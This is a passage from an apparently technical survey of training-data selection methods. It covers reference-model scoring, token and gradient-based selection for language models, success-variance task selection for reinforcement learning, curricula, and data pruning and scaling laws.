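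The published totals leave out the arithmetic for training this reference model, which saw five billion examples. With it included, JEST++ used 2.8 times less arithmetic than SigLIP instead of 4.3 times less, and Flexi-JEST++ used 4.3 times less instead of nine times less. As with RHO-LOSS, a team can spread this arithmetic over many runs by reusing the model, but someone also has to build the filtered collection.

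### Why selection helped JEST and not BERT

The cost of scoring can't be the main reason, since RHO-LOSS gained almost nothing on BERT even when scoring was free.

The reference models are a better explanation. BERT's was trained on a random fifth of the same text. Subtracting its loss could remove text that was impossible to predict, but shouldn't favour any particular kind of text. JEST's nearest equivalent was a reference model trained on loosely filtered data, and with it the gain shrank to 0.3 points. BERT's validation loss was also measured on more of the same text, and a random batch is already a representative sample of that text. JEST's tests used clean photos with accurate captions, which resemble the filtered data more than the web at large.

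Noise probably contributes. When Evans and colleagues trained on unfiltered web data, ImageNet performance fell 4.2 points with uniform sampling and 0.2 with JEST++. A caption that doesn't describe its picture is a wrong label, whereas a model can still learn something from most of a badly written web page because it contains many ordinary sentences. But noisy text alone did not make selection worthwhile for BERT, even though one of its three collections was web text with known quality problems.

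The type of loss matters too, but seems secondary. When Evans and colleagues selected image-text pairs jointly, the gain grew as they discarded more candidates, but it did not when they scored pairs one at a time. However, joint selection gained little with the weak reference model. On the same data, selecting the pairs with the highest loss helped slightly when they discarded half the candidates and did harm when they discarded more. No experiment has varied all these factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

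### Choosing tokens instead of documents

Text is also difficult to score because the loss for a page is an average over all its tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model predicts one by one. A web page might contain a good description of a coat followed by a string of order numbers. Averaging combines the predictable parts with the unpredictable ones, so whole pages end up with similar scores.

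In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) select individual tokens to train on. They first tracked the loss on each token during ordinary training. Only about a quarter of the tokens showed a marked fall in loss, about half were easy from the start, and the rest stayed hard or got harder. Their method computes the reducible loss of every token, using a reference model trained on carefully chosen text, and averages the training loss over only the highest-scoring tokens. The model still reads the other tokens as context.

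"Not All Tokens Are What You Need" tested this by continuing the pretraining of existing models on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Accuracy on nine mathematics tests was up to 30 percentage points higher than after ordinary training on the same text. As in JEST, the reference was carefully chosen and the tests resembled it.

Selecting tokens doesn't require scoring a pool of extra candidates, because the training pass already computes the model's own loss on each token. The only extra computation is one forward pass of the reference model, which takes a third as much computation as a training pass if the two models are the same size, and the program can store the results. Each step still takes at least as much arithmetic as usual, because the unselected tokens also go through the network, so all of the benefit has to come from learning more per step.

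### Selection for language models in 2026

Recent work on pretraining has mostly used gradient scores. These methods rank each document by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient on a small target set, which represents what the model should become good at. This is Chen and colleagues' score with the target set in place of the rest of the batch.

In *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. Their target set consisted of the documents in the training collection that most resembled the benchmark questions. They report accuracy 2.2 points higher on average than with random choice, an eightfold reduction in computation, and 4.7% extra computation for scoring. They gave each method the same number of training tokens and counted scoring separately. The extra computation can be small because the program scores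 only the first 512 tokens of sequences that are 6,144 or 24,576 tokens long.

The overhead is much larger in other settings. In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) ran the same method with sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, and a step took 4.4 to 7.3 times as long as a step with uniform sampling. Both measurements may be right for their own set-ups. A team with short documents will probably see an overhead closer to the one in *DAiSy*.

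Fan and colleagues tested gradient scores with five optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. They scored two candidates for every document kept. Selection usually did better than uniform sampling for the same number of training tokens. With AdamW, the most common optimiser, it lowered the target loss of a 720-million-parameter model from 3.00 to 2.89. But for the same number of tokens read, including the discarded ones, selection did worse than uniform sampling with all five optimisers. They recommend reporting both comparisons, which would have prevented much of the confusion in this field.

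#### Predicting the score

One way to reduce the computation spent on scoring is to predict the scores without running the candidates through the model. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) predicts how difficult each example will be. It reports that random order was 5% ahead early on, but that its method later improved on random order by 6–13% while adding less than 1% to the time.

Fan and Jaggi predict the gradient score itself. Each document has a stored list of 768 numbers from an existing text model. A linear formula turns these into a predicted score with negligible arithmetic, and the program trains the model on the highest-scoring documents. During training, a small extra calculation in the backward pass gives those documents' true scores. The program uses these to refit the formula every ten steps, because the scores change as the model learns. All of this adds about 5.6% to the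 arithmetic.

They trained models with 124 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, using questions and answers from five benchmarks as the target set. The table shows total machine time, loss on held-out benchmark questions, loss on ordinary web text and average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The number in brackets is how many candidates there were for every document kept.

| Method | GPU-hours | Benchmark loss | Web loss | Accuracy |
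|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 28.8 | 3.52 | 2.89 | 43.2% |
| Similarity (16) | 35.5 | 3.19 | 3.17 | 45.6% |
| DAiSy (4) | 33.7 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 45.2% |
| DAiSy (16) | 34.4 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 46.9% |
| DAiSy (64) | 43.4 | 3.04 | 3.28 | 48.5% |

DAiSy took more time than uniform sampling in every row of the table. But with four candidates it reached uniform sampling's final benchmark loss after 7.6 times fewer tokens, so a slightly longer uniform run would not have caught up. Fan and Jaggi also report that OPUS had a higher benchmark loss (3.63) than uniform sampling at equal machine time. That comparison is unfair to OPUS because its loss was measured early in a longer run, when the learning rate was still high. Each result comes from a single run.

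The loss on ordinary web text got worse as the selection became stricter. The model improved on one kind of text by seeing less of the rest, so whether this is progress depends on what people will use the model for. Fan and Jaggi also tried a target set of ordinary web pages spread evenly over 16 topics. The selected documents then looked much like a random sample, and accuracy was between 42.7% and 43.6%, about the same as with uniform sampling. This supports the explanation for the BERT result, that selection helps little when the target resembles the data that uniform sampling provides.

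The similarity method in the table ranks documents by how closely their stored numbers match the average of the target set. It ignores the model in training but still achieved about two thirds of DAiSy's gain in accuracy with 16 candidates. Simple filtering before training also did well. With a larger, 720-million-parameter model, uniform sampling reached 49.0% on the whole collection and 52.2% on a version that a classifier had filtered for educational quality. Using a target set of high-quality educational pages, DAiSy reached 52.9% with 16 candidates and 53.1% with 64.

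## Choosing tasks for reinforcement learning

A loss-based selection score needs a correct label or text to compare with the model's output. For its database queries, the shop has only a program that checks whether a query gives the right result. In this situation, trainers usually score a task by how often the model succeeds at it.

### An update from eight attempts

The model receives a request such as "list every customer who returned a coat in March" and writes several queries, usually 8 or 16. A program runs them and gives each a reward of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong, so training needs no human comparisons or reward model.

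The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. In its simplest form, it moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - p)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $y_i$, $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and $p$ is the group's mean reward, which equals the share of attempts that succeeded. Moving along $\nabla \ln \pi(y_i)$ makes an attempt more probable. The update therefore encourages attempts that did better than the group's average and discourages the others.

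If six of eight queries succeed, $p$ is 0.75, so each success gets a weight of 0.25 and each failure a weight of −0.75. If all eight succeed, every weight is 1 − 1 = 0, and if all eight fail, every weight is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases the shop has paid for eight queries and the model learns nothing from them.

A task's signal can be measured by the average squared weight. A share $p$ of the attempts have weight $1-p$, and the remaining share have weight $-p$, so

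$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_i-p)^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) derives a task's score, $p(1-p)$, as the variance of success, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the task. The score peaks at 0.25 when $p = 1/2$, where its slope, $1-2p$, is zero. A task solved in six of eight attempts scores 0.19, and one solved in seven scores 0.11.

There is a second reason to avoid the extremes. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, point out that a group gives no update with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$, where $p$ is now the model's true success rate on the task. For eight attempts:

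| True success rate | Success variance | Chance of no update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1% |
| 75% or 25% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.01 | 92% |

Sixteen attempts would cut the 43% to 19%, but would take twice as long to generate.

#### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many versions of GRPO also divide each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With seven successes out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets a weight of 0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The average squared weight is then 1 for every group with mixed results. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) accepts that its argument for success variance fails in this case, and adds that several attempts to replicate DeepSeek's R1-Zero model got much better performance without the division.

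Mahrooghi and colleagues reach a milder conclusion because they average over many groups of attempts. With the division, the average gradient is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the difference between the typical directions of successful and failed attempts. Without the division, the factor is $p(1-p)$. Both factors are largest at a success rate of one half. At 90%, the factor is 60% of its peak with the division and 36% without it. The division therefore weakens the preference for tasks with middling success rates but does not remove it.

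The difference between the two directions also varies from task to task, and the success rate gives no information about it, so two tasks that the model solves half the time can produce gradients of very different lengths.

### Older ideas: replay and curricula

Reinforcement learning researchers have long chosen training examples by how much a model is expected to learn from them. In 2015, Schaul, Quan and colleagues introduced prioritised experience replay for DQN, a network that learns to play Atari games. DQN stores its past experiences and trains on a random sample of them. Prioritised replay favours experiences with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the score the network expected from a move and its revised estimate after seeing what happened next. According to Fatemi, prioritised replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106%, where 100% is roughly a human tester's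 performance, and improved results on 41 of 49 games. Later work has found settings in which random sampling does better.

The method doesn't apply directly to language models. The query model gets one reward for a whole query, so the error on a single token gives little information about whether the task is worth repeating. Recent methods therefore choose whole tasks.

Curriculum learning, which Bengio, Louradour and colleagues described in 2009, orders training examples from easy to hard. The trainer needs a measure of difficulty, and usually fixes both the measure and the order before training starts. A score based on the model's success rate instead drops tasks that are currently too easy or too hard for the model, so the selected tasks get harder as the model improves, without anyone planning the order.

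### LILO: try many tasks, train on a few

A small gradient step raises the expected reward by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. Foster and colleagues prove that this squared length is at most the success variance multiplied by a factor that measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's attempts. The theorem assumes that the weights and the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated.

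Success variance sets an upper limit on how much the model can learn from a task, so a task with none can't help, but a task with high variance might not help either. Foster and colleagues give the example of a question that asks whether a coin just landed heads or tails. The model is right half the time, so the task gets the highest possible score, but all the model can learn is to memorise the recorded answer. Entropy had the same weakness with the shirt-dress.

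*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound instead. It considers the best model that training could reach under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. For a task with success rate $p$, it states that the distance between the two models is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The paper's own exact formula for the distance, $\ln(1-p+pe^{1/\beta}) - p/\beta$, contradicts this bound. At $p = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1$, the exact distance is 0.120, below the claimed minimum of 0.125. The claimed bound is a good approximation when the penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, the exact distance is largest for harder tasks, at a success rate of about 19% when $\beta = 0.2$. The theory therefore gives good reason to avoid tasks the model almost always or almost never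 solves, but weaker reason to aim for a success rate of exactly one half.

The LILO algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Draw four times as many tasks as the batch needs, at random.
2. Have the model attempt each one eight times, and compute $p(1-p)$.
3. Keep the quarter of the tasks with the highest scores.
4. Train on those, reusing the eight attempts if that is enough.

Foster and colleagues added it to three reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and its relatives PPO and VinePPO. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems from three datasets: GSM8K (school problems), MATH (competition problems) and ORZ57K (a mixture of 57,000 problems).

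| Algorithm | Training problems | Fewer steps | Test accuracy, uniform | Test accuracy, LILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 2.5 times | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K | 1.9 times | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 times | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 times | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 1.5 times | 35.5% | 37.1% |

The number of steps saved is measured at the uniform run's best accuracy, near its plateau, where savings tend to look largest.

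The time LILO saves depends on how long the model takes to generate its attempts. In the PPO runs, generation took 20 seconds of a 220-second step. Fourfold sampling raised the step to 280 seconds, so needing 2.5 times fewer steps made training about twice as fast. VinePPO already generates hundreds of extra attempts per problem, so LILO added only 2.5% to its step time. But the GRPO run needed only 1.5 times fewer steps. If fourfold sampling also quadrupled only the generation time there, it would save time only when generation takes less than a sixth of the original step. Generation often takes a much larger share for models that write long chains of reasoning. Spare machines can generate attempts in parallel, with the same caveat as for scoring photos.

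On MATH, LILO first chose problems with short worked solutions and gradually moved to longer ones, a curriculum that nobody had designed. On GSM8K, the model was soon solving nearly 95% of its training problems, so a fourfold pool no longer contained enough problems that the model solved only some of the time, and Foster and colleagues had to double the pool for VinePPO. Test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between training and test accuracy. It also hardly improved Oat-Zero, which had already undergone heavy reinforcement learning, although many training problems still had high success variance. LILO therefore speeds up learning on the training problems but does not improve how well that learning generalises.

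Bae and colleagues use a simpler rule. They draw problems until the batch is full, keeping only those whose success rate falls within a band, such as 20% to 80%. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 4.2 points for a three-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a seven-billion-parameter model, with less than half the gradient steps. The smaller model's largest gain was ten points on the AIME competition, or about three problems out of thirty. Filtering or ordering the problems once, before training, gave the smaller model averages of 26.3% to 28.4%, compared with 26.3% without filtering.

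### A queue of tasks

LILO forgets each score as soon as it has used it. Fatemi's scheduler, published in January 2026, keeps them, so it needs no attempts beyond those that the model trains on:

1. Take the tasks with the highest scores from the queue.
2. Have the model attempt each one eight times and train on the results.
3. Update each task's running success rate, recompute $p(1-p)$, and put the task back in the queue.

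Sorting the queue takes negligible time compared with generating attempts. But a query that the model fails eight times scores zero, sinks to the bottom and would never get another try, even if the model could solve it a thousand steps later. A query that the model always solves would also drop out, and the model may forget how to write it. To prevent this, Fatemi moves such tasks into an unsolved pool and a solved pool. Every ten steps, the scheduler retests three tasks from the unsolved pool and one from the solved pool, and returns any with mixed results to the queue. It also draws one batch in eight at random from the queue.

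New tasks start with a score of 0.2. Tasks that the model solves three, four or five times out of eight score at least 0.23, so they rank above new tasks. Tasks that it solves twice or six times score 0.19 and rank below new tasks.

Fatemi tested the scheduler on a seven-billion-parameter model with 1,000 mathematics problems and 250 steps of four problems each. The scheduler was almost always ahead of uniform sampling on two tests. Its early lead came from repeated practice on fewer than 400 of the problems, whereas uniform sampling covered all 1,000 once. When Fatemi continued training for a while, performance fluctuated and seemed to level off. The model never fully mastered a problem, so the solved pool stayed empty and the protection against forgetting was not tested.

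Part of the early lead may also come from larger updates. Choosing high-variance tasks increases the average update size, as a higher learning rate would, and Fatemi warns that ordinary learning rates can become unstable with the scheduler. Sampling tasks uniformly with a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of tasks. The experiment is only a proof of concept, which is how Fatemi presents it.

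A trainer can instead compute the scores once and keep a fixed subset. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores problems after a short warm-up run, combining success variance with how closely each problem's gradient matches the others. The model averaged 42.4% across five tests after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring problems out of 17,000, compared with 44.9% after training on all of them. The results are close, but the scores reflect the model after the warm-up and are not updated as it learns.

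### Predicting success variance before any attempt

LILO and the queue need the model to attempt a task before they can score it. With millions of tasks, the queue's records are useless because the model may never see the same task twice, and LILO generates thousands of attempts that it discards. A learned selector avoids both problems by predicting a task's score from its text.

Goldilocks RL uses a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters as the selector. For each place in the batch:

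1. The program draws eight candidate problems at random.
2. The selector predicts the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, for each one.
3. The program takes the problem with the highest prediction, or one time in five a random candidate, so that the selector also gets feedback on problems it underrates.
4. The main model attempts the problem 16 times and trains on the results.
5. The actual standard deviation becomes a training example for the selector, which learns from the 128 most recent ones.

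Mahrooghi and colleagues tested Goldilocks on OpenMathReasoning, which has more than three million problems. They compared it with uniform sampling and with prompt curriculum learning (PCL), an earlier selector that predicts the success rate on each problem and prioritises those near 50%. The last column shows how many fewer steps Goldilocks needed to reach uniform sampling's final accuracy.

| Model | Uniform | PCL | Goldilocks | Fewer steps |
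|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4B | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

Goldilocks has the best-controlled positive result in this area. Every method had eight processors, and Goldilocks used one of its eight to run the selector. With the 7B model, it reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling in less time and with fewer generated tokens. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 44.5% across four random seeds, against 40.3% for uniform sampling, and scores varied by only about half a point between seeds. However, for three of the five models, the best learning rate for uniform sampling was the highest one that Mahrooghi and colleagues tried, so a still higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

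The advantage over uniform sampling was smaller on Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems that the models trained on repeatedly, ranging from 0.3 to 4.5 points. With the 7B model, MoPPS, which keeps a record of past attempts at each problem, scored 38.9% against 36.0% for Goldilocks, which suggests that a simple record can work better than a prediction when tasks recur often enough.

#### Why a prediction of 50% can mislead

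PCL aims at the same problems of medium difficulty as Goldilocks, but did worse than uniform sampling with four of the five models. A flaw in its target may explain part of this. Suppose the shop has two equally common kinds of request that look alike to the selector. The model solves one kind 95% of the time and the other 5%. The selector's best prediction for both is 50%, which is PCL's ideal value. But the success variance of each request is only 0.05, and in about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts, all eight have the same outcome and give no update.

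In general, let $\mu$ be the average success rate of the tasks that look alike to the selector, and $\tau^2$ the variance of their true success rates. The average success variance of those tasks is

$$\mu(1-\mu) - \tau^2.$$

In the example this is 0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475. A selector that predicts the success rate learns $\mu$ but not $\tau^2$. The shirt-dress and the kimono posed the same problem, because an average of 50% covered two quite different cases. Goldilocks avoids it by predicting the spread of rewards within a group of attempts. Nearly all the groups in the example have little or no spread, so the selector learns to give both kinds of request a low score. Mahrooghi and colleagues also prove that the chance of a group with mixed results is at least twice the expected standard deviation, so if a prediction of 0.4 is correct, the chance of a useful group is at least 80%.

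The training records are consistent with this explanation. With the 7B model, PCL kept the average reward closer to 50% than Goldilocks did, but more of its groups had identical rewards.

#### Rewarding the selector for progress

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, train a selector on an estimate of how much the model improved. After each update, the program computes how much more or less probable the new model makes each of the old attempts. It multiplies that ratio by the attempt's weight, $r_i - p$, and averages. Suppose four of eight queries succeeded, and the update makes each successful one 20% more probable and each failed one 20% less so. The estimate is

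$$\frac{4 \times 1.2 \times 0.5 - 4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{8} = 0.1,$$

which means that the success rate on this task has risen by about ten points. The selector only learns about the tasks it chose, so the program divides each estimate by the chance of choosing that task, for the same reason that Katharopoulos and Fleuret weight their gradients.

Unlike success variance, this score can fall for a task on which the model's success rate stays at 50%. But the estimate uses the same attempts that the model has just trained on, so it probably overstates progress, and memorising an answer would count as improvement.

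Gu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and reported each method's best test accuracy. In Countdown, the model has to find a calculation that makes a target number. Zebra is a logic puzzle, and in ARC-1D the model has to work out a rule from patterns.

| Test | Uniform | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Zebra | 35.1% | 34.1% | 37.6% |
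| ARC-1D | 26.7% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

Actor-Curator was clearly ahead on Countdown and ARC-1D. On MATH500 it scored two points below uniform sampling, and its gain on AIME was two problems out of thirty. It took about 9% more time, which the gains on the puzzles easily justify. However, taking the best of about ten measurements favours whichever method fluctuates most.

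#### Tasks that help with other tasks

All of these scores measure a task by itself. Learning to join two tables might improve the shop's model on dozens of other queries, while learning an odd date format might improve it on one. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that choosing the task with the most expected progress is optimal if all tasks matter equally, training on one task doesn't change performance on the others, and the choice of task doesn't affect how well the model learns later. These conditions rarely hold when one network learns every task.

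Their remedy is to use a language model to predict, before training, which tasks are likely to help with which others, and to add the predicted benefits to the score. They tested it on an agent with 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. It helped most when only one target goal mattered. When all the goals mattered, it helped modestly with an agent limited to basic moves, and more with one that could reuse skills it had learned. Nobody has shown the same benefit in training language models.

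### Making use of tasks at the extremes

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model's success rate on a problem affects how much it learns from it. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each of 7,500 MATH problems 128 times. It solved 2,147 of them between 121 and 127 times. Training on these raised average accuracy on five tests by 0.1 points, while training on the same number of problems that it solved about half the time raised it by 3.4 points. The second group of problems came from a harder data set, so the content of those problems may account for some of the difference.

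Kim and colleagues then made the nearly mastered problems harder. They took one failed attempt at each problem, kept its opening part, and had the model continue from there, choosing the length of the opening that brought the success rate closest to 50%. Training on these harder versions raised average accuracy by 3.9 points without any new problems. Aiming for 25% or 75% instead gave gains of 3.6 and 3.3 points, which suggests that selection doesn't need a precise estimate of $p$.

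Tasks that the model always fails are harder to use, because there are no successful attempts to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) have the model attempt every problem 256 times to find those at or beyond its limit. In each of three rounds, they train it on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then return to ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. The share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Ordinary training didn't have the worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing tasks, but it does show that some tasks the model always fails are worth keeping if worked solutions are available.

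### When easy-to-hard order does not help

Two studies from 2026 came out against curricula, and both tested a fixed order of difficulty.

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (March 2026), Mordig, Opedal and colleagues trained six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on generated arithmetic and logic problems. They defined difficulty by a problem's structure, such as the number of reasoning steps it takes, rather than by how often the model solved it. They compared a curriculum that moved up one difficulty level per phase with uniform sampling, which mixed all levels throughout, using the same number of gradient updates for both.

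There was no consistent difference between uniform sampling and the curriculum. On arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, longer than any in training, the smaller Llama model's accuracy rose from 3% to 27% with uniform sampling and to 28% with the curriculum. The larger Llama model's accuracy rose from 44% to 87% with both. Hard-to-easy orders and mixed schedules gave similar results, as did training on worked solutions instead of rewards.

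On one type of problem, uniform sampling brought the smaller Llama model to 94% or more, although the model began by solving only 4% to 10% of the harder training problems. At that starting rate, all the attempts would have failed in around half or more of its groups of eight, giving no signal to learn from. Easy-first order might be expected to help most in this situation, but the easier problems in the mixture were apparently enough to get the model started.

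Zhu, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) found in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* that a staged curriculum did worse than uniform mixing. They built a 107-million-parameter model from scratch and trained it with GRPO on questions about a generated world of people and objects. They measured difficulty by either the length of the reasoning chain or the number of distractions around it. With 220,000 tasks in every schedule, uniform mixing beat a schedule of three blocks from easy to hard, which beat a schedule of six. The ranking was the same for both measures of difficulty, and for reasoning both forward from events and backward to a missing one.

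Zhu and colleagues suggest that each change of block wastes part of the budget, because the model has to adapt to the new tasks and partly forgets the old ones. This fits the ranking, since more blocks mean more changes. They ran each schedule only once, so small gaps could be due to chance. They also did not repeat this comparison with their larger models.

Neither study tested success variance. Under a fixed curriculum, the model trains on the same tasks as under uniform sampling but in a different order, and it can spend a whole phase on tasks it has already mastered. LILO, Fatemi's queue and the learned selectors change which tasks get attempts and revise that choice as the model learns. The negative results make it unlikely that the gains from these methods come from easy-to-hard order itself, but they don't refute the methods.

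Zhu and colleagues object more broadly that several papers reporting gains from curricula, including VCRL, which selects by reward variance, did not hold the total budget fixed. The objection applies to LILO's GRPO result, where the model made about 2.7 times as many attempts as the uniform run to reach the same accuracy. It applies much less to Goldilocks RL, which used the same hardware as its baseline. Foster and colleagues also report that in 2024 Havrilla and colleagues tried prioritised level replay, an adaptive method developed for game-playing agents, on language models and saw no improvement over PPO.

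### What developers report

Foster and colleagues summarise what some developers had published about their own task sampling by 2025. The practices differ:

- DAPO, an open-source training system, discards tasks whose attempts all succeed or all fail. This saves the gradient computation but not the generation, which has already happened.
- Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew tasks in proportion to $1-p$.
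- Llama 4, from Meta, used increasingly difficult tasks and filtered out those that gave no update.

Kimi's rule differs most from success variance. A task the model solves a quarter of the time gets three times the weight of one it solves three quarters of the time, whereas $p(1-p)$ treats them equally. Tasks the model never solves get the highest weight, even though an update based on reward minus the group mean is zero for them. The rule therefore makes sense only if the model can solve most of the tasks at least some of the time.

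Llama 4's recipe filters tasks in a way that the GRPO arithmetic supports, but it also orders them from easy to hard, which did not help in the 2026 experiments. Meta published no experiments to justify either choice, so the recipe's use in a large model is weak evidence that it works.

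## How much data a capability needs when the data are chosen

Most of the comparisons so far fix a target and count how many fewer labels, steps or attempts a method needs to reach it. A single ratio doesn't show how the saving changes as the target gets harder. Binary search on the sleeves saves more with every decimal place of precision, whereas a method that always halves the number of steps is equivalent to having twice the data, however long the run. The difference matters most for large models, because random data are least efficient for them.

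### Errors that fall as a power

When a network trains on randomly chosen data, its test error usually falls as a power of the number of examples $n$:

$$E(n) = a\,n^{-\nu}.$$

Researchers use the term scaling law for a relationship in which a model's error falls in proportion to $n^{-\nu}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Many versions add a constant for the error that no amount of data removes. Halving the rest of the error takes $2^{1/\nu}$ times as many examples, so an exponent $\nu$ of 0.5 means four times as many.

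Suppose the shop's classifier follows this law with $\nu = 0.5$ and misfiles 10% of photos after training on 10,000. It needs 40,000 photos to reach 5%, 160,000 to reach 2.5% and a million to reach 1%. The slope of the curve is $-\nu E/n$, so each additional photo lowers the error by 0.0005 percentage points at 10,000 photos and by a sixty-fourth of that at 160,000.

In practice, many exponents are smaller than 0.5. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites values of 0.35 to 0.48 for machine translation, where halving the error takes between four and seven times the data. For a large language model it cites 0.095, so ten times as much text lowers the loss only from about 3.4 to 2.8, and halving the loss would take nearly 1,500 times as much. Small drops in loss can bring large gains on practical tasks, but most added examples still contribute very little.

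### An idealised way round the power law

Sorscher and colleagues take the small exponents as a sign that most training examples are redundant. If so, one could rank the examples and discard most of them before training without hurting the model's performance, a method called data pruning.

The sleeve example shows why this could work. Suppose the staff have labelled 1,000 random shirts as short- or long-sleeved. Only the shirt with the longest short sleeves and the one with the shortest long sleeves matter, because together they locate the cut-off as precisely as all 1,000 do. With 10,000 labelled shirts, two are still enough, and they locate the cut-off ten times as precisely. Keeping a fixed share of the shirts would be wasteful, since 0.2% of 10,000 is 20 shirts and 18 of them are redundant.

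Sorscher and colleagues worked out the same effect for a linear classifier with many features. A hidden "teacher" classifier labels random examples, and a "student" classifier of the same form tries to recover its rule. With random examples, the student's error falls in proportion to $1/n$. Pruning works as follows:

1. Train a first student, the probe, briefly on all the data.
2. Compute each example's margin, which is its distance from the probe's boundary on the correct side. A small or negative margin means a hard example.
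3. Keep a share $f$ of the examples, those with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student on those alone.

If the fraction $f$ of the pool that is kept stays fixed, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the $1/n$ law. If $f$ shrinks as the pool grows, the error can keep falling at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each new random example gives less information about the boundary than the last, whereas each well-chosen example can keep giving about 1.4 bits. The pool has to grow much faster than the subset, so the theory predicts shorter training, but someone still has to collect and label the rest of the pool.

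One of the theory's two conditions is that data are plentiful. When they are scarce, keeping the hardest examples does worse than keeping random ones, and the best choice is to keep the easiest. With only a few dozen photos, the shop should train on plain coats and ordinary shirts, which give the model a rough idea of each category, and leave out the shirt-dresses. With a million photos, the model gets that rough idea anyway, and the shirt-dresses become the useful examples. A network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch. Earlier pruning studies, including Toneva and colleagues' work on forgetting, probably missed it because they started with large data sets.

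The other condition is an accurate ranking, which is much harder to meet. If the probe's boundary is tilted away from the teacher's, the examples closest to it may not be close to the real boundary. With a tilt of 10 degrees, pruning a large pool to less than 24% of its size brings no further gain, and with 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Past these limits, the error follows a power law again.

### What pruning achieved on images

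On house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues found that error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested, provided they pruned larger pools more severely. On house numbers, this depended on the ranking. Error fell faster than a power law when the network used to rank the examples had trained for 40 epochs, but only as a power law when it had trained for four.

ImageNet, with about a thousand categories, was a harder test. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking its images, and most of those that had worked on small data sets did poorly. The best could discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. This cuts the data needed by a factor of 1.25, far less than an exponential reduction. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out uninformative pictures, so a less filtered collection might allow more pruning. Every ranking also made rare categories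 rarer, and the researchers had to restore some balance between the classes to keep accuracy up.

The best existing ranking scored an image by how much its presence in the training set raises the network's probability of labelling it correctly, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation to estimate. A much simpler score did about as well when at least 70–80% of the data was kept. It groups the images by their features in a network trained without labels, and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group. The score doesn't need labels, so a shop could use it to prune photos before its staff label them.

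*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that rankings of this kind generally fail once they keep about 30% of the data or less. The predicted exponential improvement depends on keeping an ever smaller share, so it requires rankings that work in that range. The clearest exception is fine-tuning. Sorscher and colleagues took a network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, where a chosen 10% of the images worked as well as all of them. For networks trained from scratch, the measured savings look more like a modest constant factor than a new scaling law.

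### The best subset depends on the training budget

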